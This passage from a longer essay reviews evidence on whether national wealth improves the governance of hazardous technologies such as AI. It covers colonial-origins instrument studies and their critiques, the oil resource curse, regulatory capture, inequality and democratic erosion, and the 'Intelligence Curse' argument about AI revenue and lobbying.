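They still think the burden of proof is on those who want to slow down technology in general. In their view, slowing it lowers the total risk only if policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer and more careful future sooner. They also deny that their paper is an argument against regulation, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from getting strict regulation sooner.

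Policy seems to be failing to some degree. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without any special concern for the distant future. If they are right, today's rich countries spend less on safety than their own citizens' valuations would justify.

Ignorance of the risk may be a bigger problem for AI than for pollution or roads. A government can check whether a new speed limit works by counting road deaths each year, but it has no similar count for existential catastrophes. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of AI safety research lowers the risk. Gan models a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than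 a year. In the paper's main scenario, the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. A rich society might therefore be willing to pay for safety without knowing whether its spending reduces the risk.

Finally, those who decide how much risk to take may bear only a small part of it. If a company's owners would suffer a thousandth of the harm from an accident, self-interest gives them reason to spend only about a thousandth of what preventing it is worth to everyone. Making them richer doesn't change that fraction. Rival states that share a risk have a similar problem. Jones thinks that AI companies' decisions impose huge risks of this kind on others, and he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. In the Gilson article, he describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may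 prefer that all slow down but reasons that the race will go on without it and that it might be safer than the others.

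## The view that institutions come first and wealth follows

Lipset, Treisman and the economists who expect richer people to buy more safety all argue that wealth leads to better government. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argue the reverse. They think that good political and economic institutions usually have old origins, that they make a country rich, and that growth alone does little to improve bad ones. Part of their evidence is the 2008 study of income and democracy, in which the association disappeared once they compared each country only with itself over time. The rest of their case depends heavily on a study of how many Europeans died in the colonies.

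### Settler mortality as an instrument

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) tried to measure how much institutions affect income. They used the death rates that Europeans faced in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries as an instrument for institutions.

Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and demanded the property rights and checks on government that they knew from home. The colonial powers sent few settlers to places where they were likely to die, and set up "extractive" states there to move wealth to Europe. Leopold's Congo was the extreme case. People at the time knew the risks. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because too many of them would die there, and chose Australia instead.

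These institutions often outlasted colonial rule. A small elite that inherited an extractive state could live off it and had little reason to pay for a better one. Mobutu, for example, brought back forced labour in Zaire. In the settler colonies, people who had invested under secure property rights had a reason to defend those rights.

The study covers 64 former colonies. Its measure of institutions is a commercial rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe foreign investments were from seizure by the government between 1985 and 1995. Sorting the countries into four groups by settler mortality gives these typical figures:

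| Settler mortality | European deaths per 1,000 a year | Population of European descent in 1900 | Protection from seizure | Income per capita in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 32% | 7.9 | $7,300 |
| Second lowest | 74 | 26% | 6.5 | $4,400 |
| Second highest | 134 | 8% | 6.0 | $2,300 |
| Highest | 545 | 0.5% | 5.9 | $1,300 |

The top and bottom rows give a rough version of the instrumental-variable estimate. They differ by 1.7 in log income and by 2.0 in the protection score, so each point of protection corresponds to about 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 in log income.

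Acemoglu and colleagues use all the countries. In the first stage, each one-unit increase in log mortality lowers the protection score by 0.61, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.13. Mortality alone accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the score. In the second stage, each point of protection raises log income by 0.94, multiplying income by about 2.6. Chile was more than 11 times as rich as Nigeria, and by this estimate, giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could raise its income as much as sevenfold in the long run.

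The design tests the effect of institutions on income because today's income cannot have caused deaths in the nineteenth century. But it can't rule out that wealth also affects institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues think it "quite likely" that rich economies choose or can afford better ones. Measuring that effect requires an instrument that shifts income, such as oil prices, or another method, like the one the economists Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay later tried.

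The estimate of 0.94 is also much larger than the 0.52 from an ordinary regression, a suspicious pattern that Lal and colleagues found in political science. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the protection score, which would pull the ordinary estimate towards zero. When they correct for these errors using a second measure of institutions, the formal constraints on a country's executive, they get 0.87. Measurement error could plausibly explain the gap, but this check doesn't address reverse causation.

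### Whether disease had other effects

The exclusion restriction here is that past death rates among Europeans affect a country's income today only through its institutions. This fails if the diseases themselves also keep countries poor. Malaria and yellow fever caused about 80 percent of European deaths in the tropics, and malaria is still common in many of the same places.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that these diseases mostly killed newcomers, while local adults had acquired some immunity. In Bengal and Madras, local troops serving with the British army died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain. British troops in Bengal and Madras died at 70 to 170 per 1,000. Adding the present prevalence of malaria to the regression lowers the estimate from 0.94 to 0.69, which is still statistically significant. Using past epidemics of yellow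 fever, which has since mostly disappeared, as the instrument gives an estimate of 0.91.

These checks help, but the argument about immunity applies to adults. Most people who die of malaria are children, and repeated infections may hold back the schooling of those who survive. The table also gives some reason for concern, because typical income falls by about 70 percent between its second and fourth rows while the protection score falls by only 0.6. With 15 to 18 countries in each group, this may be noise, but one would also expect it if disease lowered income in ways other than through institutions.

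### Whether the death rates are reliable

The economist David Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, checked the historical sources for the death rates. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. For the other 36, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used one from a country they thought had similar diseases. The rates for Mali and six other countries, including Angola and Uganda, came from French campaigns in western Mali. The rates for 16 Latin American countries are based on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with soldiers' deaths.

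Albouy also objects to combining death rates for soldiers in barracks with those for soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and died of disease far more often. Campaign rates are more common in the data for countries where property is insecure today, which makes the theory look stronger than it should. A few other rates come from African labourers working under harsh conditions.

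When Albouy keeps only the 28 countries with their own mortality rates and controls for whether those rates come from campaigns or labourers, the first-stage coefficient shrinks from −0.61 to −0.35, with a standard error of 0.22. This coefficient is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and with an instrument that weak, the effect of institutions could be almost anything.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) reply that nothing justifies discarding nearly 60 percent of the sample, because army doctors and life insurers left plenty of other evidence of how deadly these places were. They add that colonial soldiers marched and camped whether or not they were on campaign, and that Albouy's classification conflicts with the historical record in at least ten cases.

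Acemoglu and colleagues' best answer is to cap every death rate at 250 per 1,000 a year, a leading nineteenth-century authority's figure for the unhealthiest places. The first-stage coefficient then strengthens to −0.94, and the estimated effect of institutions is 0.82, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 1.19. The cap makes sense as a description of settlers' behaviour, since a one-in-four chance of dying within a year would already deter almost everyone. It also limits the influence of the Gambia, which combines an extreme death rate with a fairly good score for its institutions. When they apply the cap or exclude the Gambia, they find that the relationship holds even in Albouy's 28 countries, though they concede that his campaign variable matters more in a sample that small.

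Albouy calls the cap ad hoc and says it erases much of the variation within Africa. But the cap's exact level seems to matter little. In an earlier version of the reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), the three economists report very similar results with caps of 100, 350 and 400.

Healthier colonies probably did end up with more secure property, but the size of the effect on income is much less certain. In the 2001 study, the estimate falls to 0.58 without the African countries and rises to 1.28 without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is not statistically significant among African countries alone.

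### Whether settlers brought institutions or skills

Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer raise an objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that better mortality data would not resolve. They accept that it mattered where Europeans settled, but point out that settlers brought knowledge and skills as well as ideas about government. When they put schooling and constraints on the executive into the same instrumented regression, schooling predicts income and the constraints do not. Albouy makes a similar point about the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where he says Europeans "imported their entire civilization".

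Glaeser and his co-authors also object to how economists measure institutions. An institution is supposed to be a lasting constraint on rulers, but the protection score reflects how rulers have behaved. A dictator who leaves investors alone because he wants growth will score well, even if nothing prevents him from seizing their factories next year. Acemoglu and colleagues cite North and South Korea as an obvious case of institutions making the difference. Glaeser and his co-authors reply that South Korea was also a dictatorship when it pulled ahead, and became a democracy later. They think, much as Lipset did, that poor countries often escape poverty through good policies, sometimes under dictators, and improve their political institutions afterwards.

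Acemoglu and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection about measurement in 2001, when they wrote that the risk of expropriation is probably "an equilibrium outcome" of more fundamental institutions. They reported similar results with constraints on the executive, and controlling for the share of the population with European ancestry barely changed the estimate.

Acemoglu, Francisco Gallego and Robinson replied more fully on schooling in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014). They argue that some earlier studies estimated an effect of schooling four or five times as large as research on individual wages supports. When they use historical differences in schooling and control for institutions, the effect of schooling falls to a plausible size and the effect of institutions remains.

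The two explanations are hard to separate completely because the same settlers built both the schools and the courts. The objection about measurement seems more important for dangerous technologies. A safety agency may have a good record only because the current government finds it convenient to leave it alone, and that record would not show how the agency would fare under a government that wanted to interfere.

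### Critical junctures

Colonisation is one example of what Acemoglu and Robinson call a critical juncture, a large shock that sets countries on different and lasting political and economic paths. The countries differ only slightly beforehand, but those differences determine how each one responds. Their book *Why Nations Fail* (2012) gives the Black Death as another example. The plague made labour scarce across Europe. Peasants in the west used their new bargaining power to escape feudal obligations, but landlords in the east were somewhat stronger and eventually tightened serfdom.

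Atlantic trade was a later juncture. *Non-Modernization* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2022) describes how it enriched English merchants who had no place in the governing coalition. These merchants and a new class of commercial farmers pressed for more power, which helped bring about the Civil War in 1642 and the Glorious Revolution in 1688. On this view, England's wealth and its constitutional government grew out of the same struggle.

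Treisman doubts that such old events explain much about politics today. Among former colonies, settler mortality accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in democracy. Panama and Indonesia had high settler mortality, yet both have been democracies for decades. It is also unclear why so many countries have changed course if their paths were set hundreds of years ago.

This finding does not invalidate the 2001 study, which was about the security of property. Mortality explains more than a quarter of the variation in that security. As Acemoglu and colleagues noted, an instrument doesn't have to be the main cause of institutions, as long as it shifts them for reasons unrelated to income. But Treisman's figure damages the broader claim that colonial history, rather than income, explains which countries are democratic now. Any theory of critical junctures also has to explain how countries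 change paths.

### Three kinds of state

*Non-Modernization* is partly an attempt to do that. Acemoglu and Robinson rate countries on the state's capacity to impose its will and on society's capacity to organise and make itself heard, through institutions or protest. They think countries tend towards one of three combinations of the two, which they name after Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's term for the state.

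Under an Absent Leviathan, society is strong enough to stop a state from forming. The example given is the Melanesian island of Kitava, where the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski recorded a myth in which brothers and nephews kill their kinsman Mokatuboda, a headman who could make rain fall on his own fields. People who see anyone rich or powerful as a threat can stay free of rulers, but they also discourage the large-scale trade and saving that growth requires.

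Under a Despotic Leviathan, the state dominates society, and people become less able to organise against it. China is the main example. Such a state's economy can grow quickly, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that growth tends to strengthen the regime. The state and the elites around it direct the growth and take credit for it, which makes their rule look more legitimate. Growth also gives them more resources to repress opponents or win supporters. China's income per head is already about 20 percent higher than Britain's was in 1945, when Britain was a democracy building a welfare state, yet Chinese politics has become more closed.

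Under a Shackled Leviathan, as in England and modern Taiwan, the state and society grow stronger together. A more capable state is harder to monitor, so citizens have to become better organised to keep up with it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect. People who can rein in the state are also more willing to cooperate with it by giving it information and letting it regulate them. A shackled state can therefore become more capable than a despotic one.

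Treisman expects the effect of income to show only once a dictator leaves. He thinks it is too early to call China an exception, because its income per head was under $15,000 in 2016 and authoritarian rule is still quite common at that level.

Taiwan is a difficult case for Acemoglu and Robinson. The Kuomintang ruled it despotically for decades while it industrialised, and by the 1990s popular demand for democracy was forcing political change. They accept that economic modernization was one of the root causes, but deny that this supports modernization theory, because the change also depended on people reinterpreting Confucian ideas to justify democracy, and nothing guaranteed that they would succeed. That is a good argument against an automatic link between wealth and democracy, but Lipset and Treisman only claimed that wealth changes the odds. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is also hard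 to use for prediction, since an observer applying it in 1975 would probably have put both Taiwan and South Korea on the despotic path.

In *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria* (2025), Acemoglu and Robinson try to explain how a society can change so fast. They distinguish a "culture set", the slowly changing stock of ideas and customs that people can draw on, from a "cultural configuration", a way of combining them that justifies a political order. The configuration can change within a few years. For example, the Confucian idea of the Way, which defines virtuous behaviour, is abstract enough to support hierarchy in mainland China and democracy in Taiwan. Change is harder where ideas are tightly connected, as caste, religious duty and occupation traditionally are in India.

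This differs from Inglehart and Welzel's account, in which values change over generations as people grow up more secure. In the Acemoglu and Robinson framework, a poor country might change quickly while a rich one might not change at all. This makes the theory harder to test, because it is much easier to identify a new configuration after a revolution than to predict one beforehand.

### What this implies for control of a new hazard

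Acemoglu and Robinson do not discuss hazardous technologies, but their position bears on whether rich countries can be trusted to govern them. It implies that wealth can be a sign of good government without causing it. If Britain and the United States are rich because of old constraints on power, those constraints are available when a new hazard appears, and someone who trusts rich countries to handle it will often be right. But that trust would be misplaced in a country that grew rich on the despotic path. Their position also gives no reason to expect further growth to make any country better at governing these technologies.

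A regulator depends on information that other people hold, such as an engineer's doubts about a valve or a hospital's record of unexplained deaths. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right that people share more with a state they can restrain, a despotic state should learn about problems later, even with excellent inspectors. It can also hide its own failures more easily, and extra revenue may help it do so.

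Constraints on the state are not enough, however. The protection score in the 2001 study is higher when governments leave investors' property alone, but a regulator sometimes has to close a factory or ban a profitable product. A country could score well on this measure and still be unable to control its companies. The two scales in *Non-Modernization* also don't treat firms separately, though firms can use the same freedoms as other citizens to organise and press the state for favours. In an example Acemoglu and colleagues give from colonial Africa, the British government supported grain prices in Kenya, where European commercial farmers could put pressure on officials, but held down the price of cocoa in Ghana, which had few such farmers.

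On this view, a rich state will govern a new hazard well only if society can already constrain both the state and the firms involved. These constraints must exist beforehand because the technology may make governments or companies more powerful faster than citizens can organise. Two equally rich states with different constraints should therefore have different safety records, and a state that doubles its income while its constraints stay the same should govern hazards little better. The risk Kuznets curve implies, by contrast, that the same doubling could bring much stricter control.

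## The view that the source and ownership of wealth decide

Other scholars think the effect of a rise in national income depends on where the new money comes from and who receives it. A government that relies on taxes from millions of workers and firms needs them to be productive and fairly willing to pay, while one that owns an oil field needs them much less.

Treisman points out that only three kinds of country have ever had incomes above about $25,000 per person: developed democracies, a handful of dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. He drew up these groups after looking at the data, which end in 2016, and one group has a single member, so the grouping is more a description than a test. But oil seems to account for most of the rich autocracies. Since 1973, the correlation between income and democracy across countries has disappeared in some years. When Treisman leaves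 out countries that produce more than $2,000 worth of oil or gas per person a year, the correlation stays between 0.40 and 0.68.

### How the resource curse is supposed to work

The resource curse is the claim that wealth from oil or minerals weakens accountable government. The argument starts with rent, which is income above the cost of production, earned by controlling something scarce. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent, and it goes to whoever controls the field.

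A ruler who collects that rent can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how the government spends their money. He can also use it to create state jobs, subsidise petrol and pay for a larger security force. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) draws these claims from case studies, mostly of the Middle East. He also cites a specialist who doubts the claim about taxes, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the region had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

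Oil exports also push up the exchange rate, which makes a country's other exports more expensive abroad and holds back manufacturing. Treisman adds that without textile and clothing factories, fewer women take paid work, and that people in the major oil states have less education than is typical at their level of income. So the country becomes rich without much of the schooling and independent employment that Lipset thought would make it democratic.

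### The evidence from oil

Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to predict a democracy score from 0 to 10. His equation controls for the score five years earlier, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and worldwide changes from year to year. The terms that matter here are

−0.0346 × fuel exports as a percentage of GDP + 0.922 × log income

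Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head discovers oil and exports $10 billion worth a year, or $500 a head. Its income rises to $1,300, adding about 0.45 to the predicted score. But oil exports now make up 38 percent of GDP, which subtracts about 1.33, for a net loss of about 0.9 points. If the estimates are taken at face value, the same $500 a head from factories would have raised the score by 0.45. The loss from oil is much smaller in richer countries. Ross puts it at only 0.16 if the country had started at $8,000 a head.

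Exports of other minerals had a similar effect to oil, while food exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private growers. Ross had less success in showing how oil causes harm, because the factors he tested left most of the association with oil unexplained. The association shrank by 17 percent when he controlled for how much revenue came from taxes on people and companies, and by 6 or 7 percent when he controlled for government consumption or military spending.

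A more serious problem is that oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross added country fixed effects, a result he reports in a footnote. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this point in a 2011 study that compared countries with themselves over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no resource curse, and judged that 45 of the 53 states that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

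In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of those two centuries contain little evidence about oil's effects. Seven Western companies also kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

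From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and the difference remains after controlling for country fixed effects. Andersen and Ross also object to the count of 53 states because, although many of these became more democratic, countries without oil made much more progress over the same period.

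This is some of the best evidence that ownership matters, since many of these countries had oil both before and after the change. But oil prices also soared in 1973–74 and 1978–79. Governments took control of the rents just as the rents became much larger, so the two effects are hard to separate.

If oil money helps autocrats stay in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries past their peak year of production. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among these oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests and electoral competition increased, as the theory predicts. However, countries that peaked after 1980 did not catch up with countries that had no oil, and only stopped falling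 further behind them.

Researchers still disagree about the resource curse. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil rents on three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the apparent global curse comes from particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. But Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical review of 29 studies that found a negative effect overall. He also notes that bad government tends to discourage oil exploration, which should make the curse harder to detect.

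Oil has probably helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. The evidence that it harms established democracies is much weaker, and Ross's review describes those findings as mixed. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that found oil with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. Oil reduced democracy in most of the 12 in the long run, but not in those that were already highly democratic. Norway, which had a stable democracy and a competent bureaucracy before it found oil, is the usual example.

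### When an industry holds the wealth

In most rich countries, private companies own the hazardous industries, and the corresponding worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

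The argument depends on who has enough at stake to get involved. Suppose a safety rule would cost four companies $250 million each per year and would remove a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for 300 million people. If a life is worth $10 million, the rule is worth $10 a year to each person and $3 billion a year in total, three times its cost. But hardly anyone will study a draft regulation for $10, while each company can justify hiring a team of lawyers. The companies may also employ most of the experts the regulator needs to consult, and may be able to offer its staff better-paid jobs.

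One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers had more trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances, because trucks threatened them most there. The quality of the roads also mattered, so the rules partly served their official purpose.

Stigler was mainly interested in companies that want regulation because it keeps out competitors. A company's support for strict rules therefore does not prove that the rules serve the public. Capture is also not inevitable. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later argued that politicians also need votes and so rarely give an industry everything it wants. A disaster can make voters care about a rule they had ignored, and critics have often accused nuclear and aviation regulators of capture after an accident.

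Capture makes it harder to predict how growth affects safety. Richer citizens will pay more to avoid a risk, but a richer industry can spend more on resisting them. A country could become much wealthier without improving its rules if most of the gain went to the companies those rules would restrict.

### Inequality and the erosion of democracy

Concentrated wealth may also damage the wider political system. Rau and Stokes, in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. They counted a democracy as eroding when an elected leader had weakened both the checks from courts and legislatures and those from voters, the press and civic groups. They found 23 cases in 22 countries.

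They then estimated how the chance of erosion varies with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has everything:

| Level of inequality | Gini coefficient | Chance that democracy is eroding in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 26.4 | 4% |
| United States | 38.4 | 8.4% |
| South Africa | Highest in the study | 31% |

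These figures aren't the yearly chance that erosion begins. An average spell lasted nine years, and the model counts every one of them.

National income was a weaker predictor than inequality. It made no apparent difference when Rau and Stokes controlled only for inequality, but higher income seemed to offer some protection when they also controlled for the year. In that second model, moving a typical democracy from the middle of the inequality ranking to the top quarter raised the risk more than twice as much as moving it from the middle of the income ranking to the bottom quarter. Older democracies were no safer than young ones. A better bureaucracy did not clearly help either, though the measure of bureaucratic quality was crude.

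The link with inequality held when Rau and Stokes compared each country with itself over time, but in that test higher income was also associated with a lower risk of erosion, so the study doesn't show that wealth offers no protection. Its 1,922 yearly observations include only 23 spells of erosion, and something else that changes within countries could be driving both inequality and erosion. Rau and Stokes think political polarization partly explains the link, because inequality increases it and voters who despise the other party are more willing to excuse their own leader.

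The study did not look at safety regulation. But leaders who erode democracy harass journalists, weaken courts and defy legislative oversight, and the public needs journalists, courts and legislators to find out whether a reactor or laboratory is safe. A rich country could therefore become worse at controlling hazards without becoming poorer.

### Whether income from AI would work like oil

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) think AI could give rich democracies the incentives of an oil state. They start from the idea that governments build schools and tolerate demanding citizens partly because productive citizens pay taxes. Advanced AI, like oil, takes a lot of capital to develop, and a few companies and states may control it. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, governments will get their revenue from those companies and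 have less reason to invest in anyone else.

They expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil eventually runs out, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, whereas AI might replace them too. They think a country can avoid the curse by having strong institutions in place beforehand, as Norway did, or by keeping human work at the centre of its economy.

The argument is mostly about living standards and political power, but it also applies to safety. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be reluctant to shut down a dangerous model, much as an oil state would be reluctant to close its largest field.

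In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, Simon Lermen objects that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevent the curse. He also finds the scenario implausible, because AI progress would have to stop after AI could do every job but before it became dangerous. The first objection is fair, though the case for strong institutions doesn't rest on those two countries alone. The second may be right about the long run, but governments could become dependent on AI revenue well before AI could do every job.

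Andersen and Ross find that the oil curse appeared only after governments took the rents from private companies in the 1970s. Private companies own the leading AI models in the United States, which is more like the oil industry before that change, so capture may be the more immediate danger there. The comparison is imperfect, because most of the old oil companies were foreign to the countries where they drilled, while American AI companies can lobby their own government. The oil evidence is more worrying for autocracies such as China, where AI revenue might help the existing rulers stay in power.

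Drago and Laine could reply that oil left Norwegians with their jobs and their bargaining power, and that AI might not. If so, Norway's success is weaker evidence than it seems. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) also argues that AI could differ from earlier automation, because it can automate cognitive tasks, has global reach and matters to national security. But he thinks it could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. No country has yet lived mainly on income from AI, so for now this is an argument by analogy.

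### AI money so far

Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their revenue to tell whether the curse is taking hold. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5 percent in the average OECD country in 2022. The US federal government is far from being an oil state by this test, since it still raised more than 80 percent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes in the 2025 fiscal year, and only about 9 percent from corporate income tax.

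AI matters much more to American growth than to American tax revenue. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. That category includes computing unrelated to AI, and the figure does not subtract imports, which make up much of the equipment. It also measures money going into the industry, whereas the curse would come from income that the industry produces. Still, a government may hesitate to restrain an industry that drives so much of the country's growth, even if the industry pays little tax.

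Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, at that point the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Drago and Laine would predict a decline, but the share had been falling since about 2000, long before AI could have had much effect.

Political spending is easier to connect to the industry. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes separate state AI rules and supports a single, lighter national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic also lobbied the federal government directly, each spending roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though much of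 its lobbying concerned other issues.

These sums show how much companies are willing to pay for influence, but not how much influence they get. They also show that the industry is divided, which may make capture harder. Anthropic's donation could reflect concern about safety or a hope that regulation will hurt its competitors more than itself, and the amount is consistent with either motive. The content of the rules would be better evidence. Stigler's theory would easily explain a costly licence that every small developer had to buy, but would less easily explain strict inspections that applied only to the largest companies, including the donor.

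## Does rising income make countries more democratic?

Rich countries could be more democratic for two reasons. Dictatorships might become democracies more often as they get richer, or rich democracies might collapse less often than poor ones. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi drew this distinction in 1997 and concluded that only the second explanation was right. In their view, a country can become democratic at any income, but it is more likely to stay democratic if it is rich.

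Rich countries would be more likely to be democracies even if income only helped existing democracies survive. Suppose every dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of becoming a democracy each year, whatever its income, while a democracy has a 12 percent chance of collapsing if it is poor and a 0.5 percent chance if it is rich. In the long run, 14 percent of poor countries will be democracies (2 / (2 + 12)), compared with 80 percent of rich ones (2 / (2 + 0.5)).

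*Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes, 2003) reports the rates of democratic collapse that Przeworski, Limongi and two colleagues calculated for 1950 to 1990. Democracies with incomes below $1,000 a head, in 1985 dollars, collapsed at a rate of 12 percent a year. At that rate, a new democracy would have about a 28 percent chance of lasting a decade. No democracy with an income above $7,000 a head collapsed.

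Dictatorships also became democracies more often at higher incomes, but less consistently. The yearly rate was under 1 percent below $1,000, about 6 percent between $6,000 and $7,000, and 2.9 percent above $7,000. Przeworski and Limongi took this uneven pattern as evidence that development does not create democracy. But the data contain only 33 country-years of dictatorship in the $6,000 to $7,000 range and 35 above it, so the 6 percent rate reflects two transitions and the 2.9 percent rate reflects one. Boix and Stokes argue that few rich dictatorships remained because many had already become democracies at lower incomes.

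Boix and Stokes also object to Przeworski and Limongi's theory. Przeworski and Limongi suggested that people in rich countries stick with elections because extra money matters less to them, so they gain less from seizing power. Boix and Stokes turned this into a formal model and found that it applies to dictators too. As a country gets richer, its dictator has more reason to accept elections instead of risking a damaging fight to keep everything.

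Their main evidence comes from extending the data back to the mid-nineteenth century. In this longer record, development has a large effect on transitions to democracy, mostly because of the first wave of democratization in Western Europe. In a later book, Przeworski and his colleagues found a small but statistically significant effect even in the postwar data, although they estimated a far larger effect on whether democracies survive.

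Income still leaves a lot unexplained. Boix and Stokes open with the example of Chile and Benin. Both were dictatorships in 1985, though Chile was about three times as rich. Chile returned to elected government in 1990, and Benin held competitive elections in 1991.

### What happened when countries were compared with themselves

All of this work compared rich countries with poor ones. Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) instead compared each country with itself over time. They used the equation introduced earlier, which also accounts for how much a country's score persists from one period to the next. Their main sample has 945 observations of 150 countries.

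| How they estimated the effect of income | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate plus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With the previous score in the equation** | | | |
| No country fixed effects | 0.072 | 0.010 | 0.092 |
| Country fixed effects | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.080 |
| **Without the previous score** | | | |
| No country fixed effects | 0.233 | 0.013 | 0.259 |
| Country fixed effects | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.146 |
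| Fixed effects, savings as instrument | −0.035 | 0.094 | 0.153 |
| Fixed effects, trading partners' income as instrument | −0.213 | 0.150 | 0.087 |

With fixed effects, the estimate falls from 0.072 to 0.010 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. With Polity, a second index of democracy, the estimate is −0.006. Results were similar when Acemoglu and colleagues added controls for education, population and age structure, and when they left out former socialist countries.

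The savings instrument works because countries that save more tend to be richer later. A savings rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with an income about 15 percent higher in the next period. The other instrument is the sum of the incomes of each country's trading partners, with more weight given to partners whose trade with the country was larger relative to its economy. A German boom would therefore raise predicted income more in Austria than in Mexico.

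Trading partners might also spread democracy directly, which would violate the exclusion restriction. Acemoglu and colleagues checked this by adding the partners' democracy scores and found no statistically significant effect. But the estimate was −0.137 with a standard error of 0.635, so the check could easily have missed a large effect.

### How much the near-zero estimate rules out

Acemoglu and colleagues call their fixed-effects estimate fairly precise and say that two standard errors exclude effects greater than 0.008. But the upper bound on the coefficient is 0.010 + 2 × 0.035 = 0.080, ten times as high. The 0.008 figure makes sense only as the effect of a 10 percent rise in income (0.080 × 0.095 ≈ 0.008), the unit they use for the older estimate shortly before.

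The older estimate of 0.072 is therefore within the margin of error. The paper says only that the margin "almost" excludes it, but a reader who takes 0.008 as a limit on the coefficient would think the paper had clearly ruled out 0.072.

The case against a large income effect is stronger in the long run. Without fixed effects, the democracy score is very persistent, and the long-run effect of income is 0.072 / (1 − 0.706), or about 0.245. With fixed effects, persistence falls to 0.379, so even a coefficient of 0.080 would imply a long-run effect of only about 0.13. The estimates without the previous score support a similar conclusion, since their upper bound of 0.146 is well below 0.233. Another method, designed to correct the bias that arises with few observations per country, gave −0.129 with a standard error of 0.076, which does exclude 0.072.

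The study is therefore good evidence that permanent differences between countries explain much of the raw correlation, but weaker evidence that income has no effect. A coefficient of 0.146 would mean that doubling a country's income raised its score by 0.10, which would be a meaningful effect.

Acemoglu and colleagues still had to explain why rich countries are democratic now. Between 1500 and 2000, countries that grew more did become more democratic, with a coefficient of 0.134 across 135 countries. The coefficient falls to 0.061 after they control for when each country became independent and how much its early institutions constrained the executive. Among former colonies, the relationship disappears once they also control for population density in 1500. They attribute the long-run relationship to critical junctures, but concede that income might cause democracy over periods much longer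 than a century.

### Longer records and capped scores

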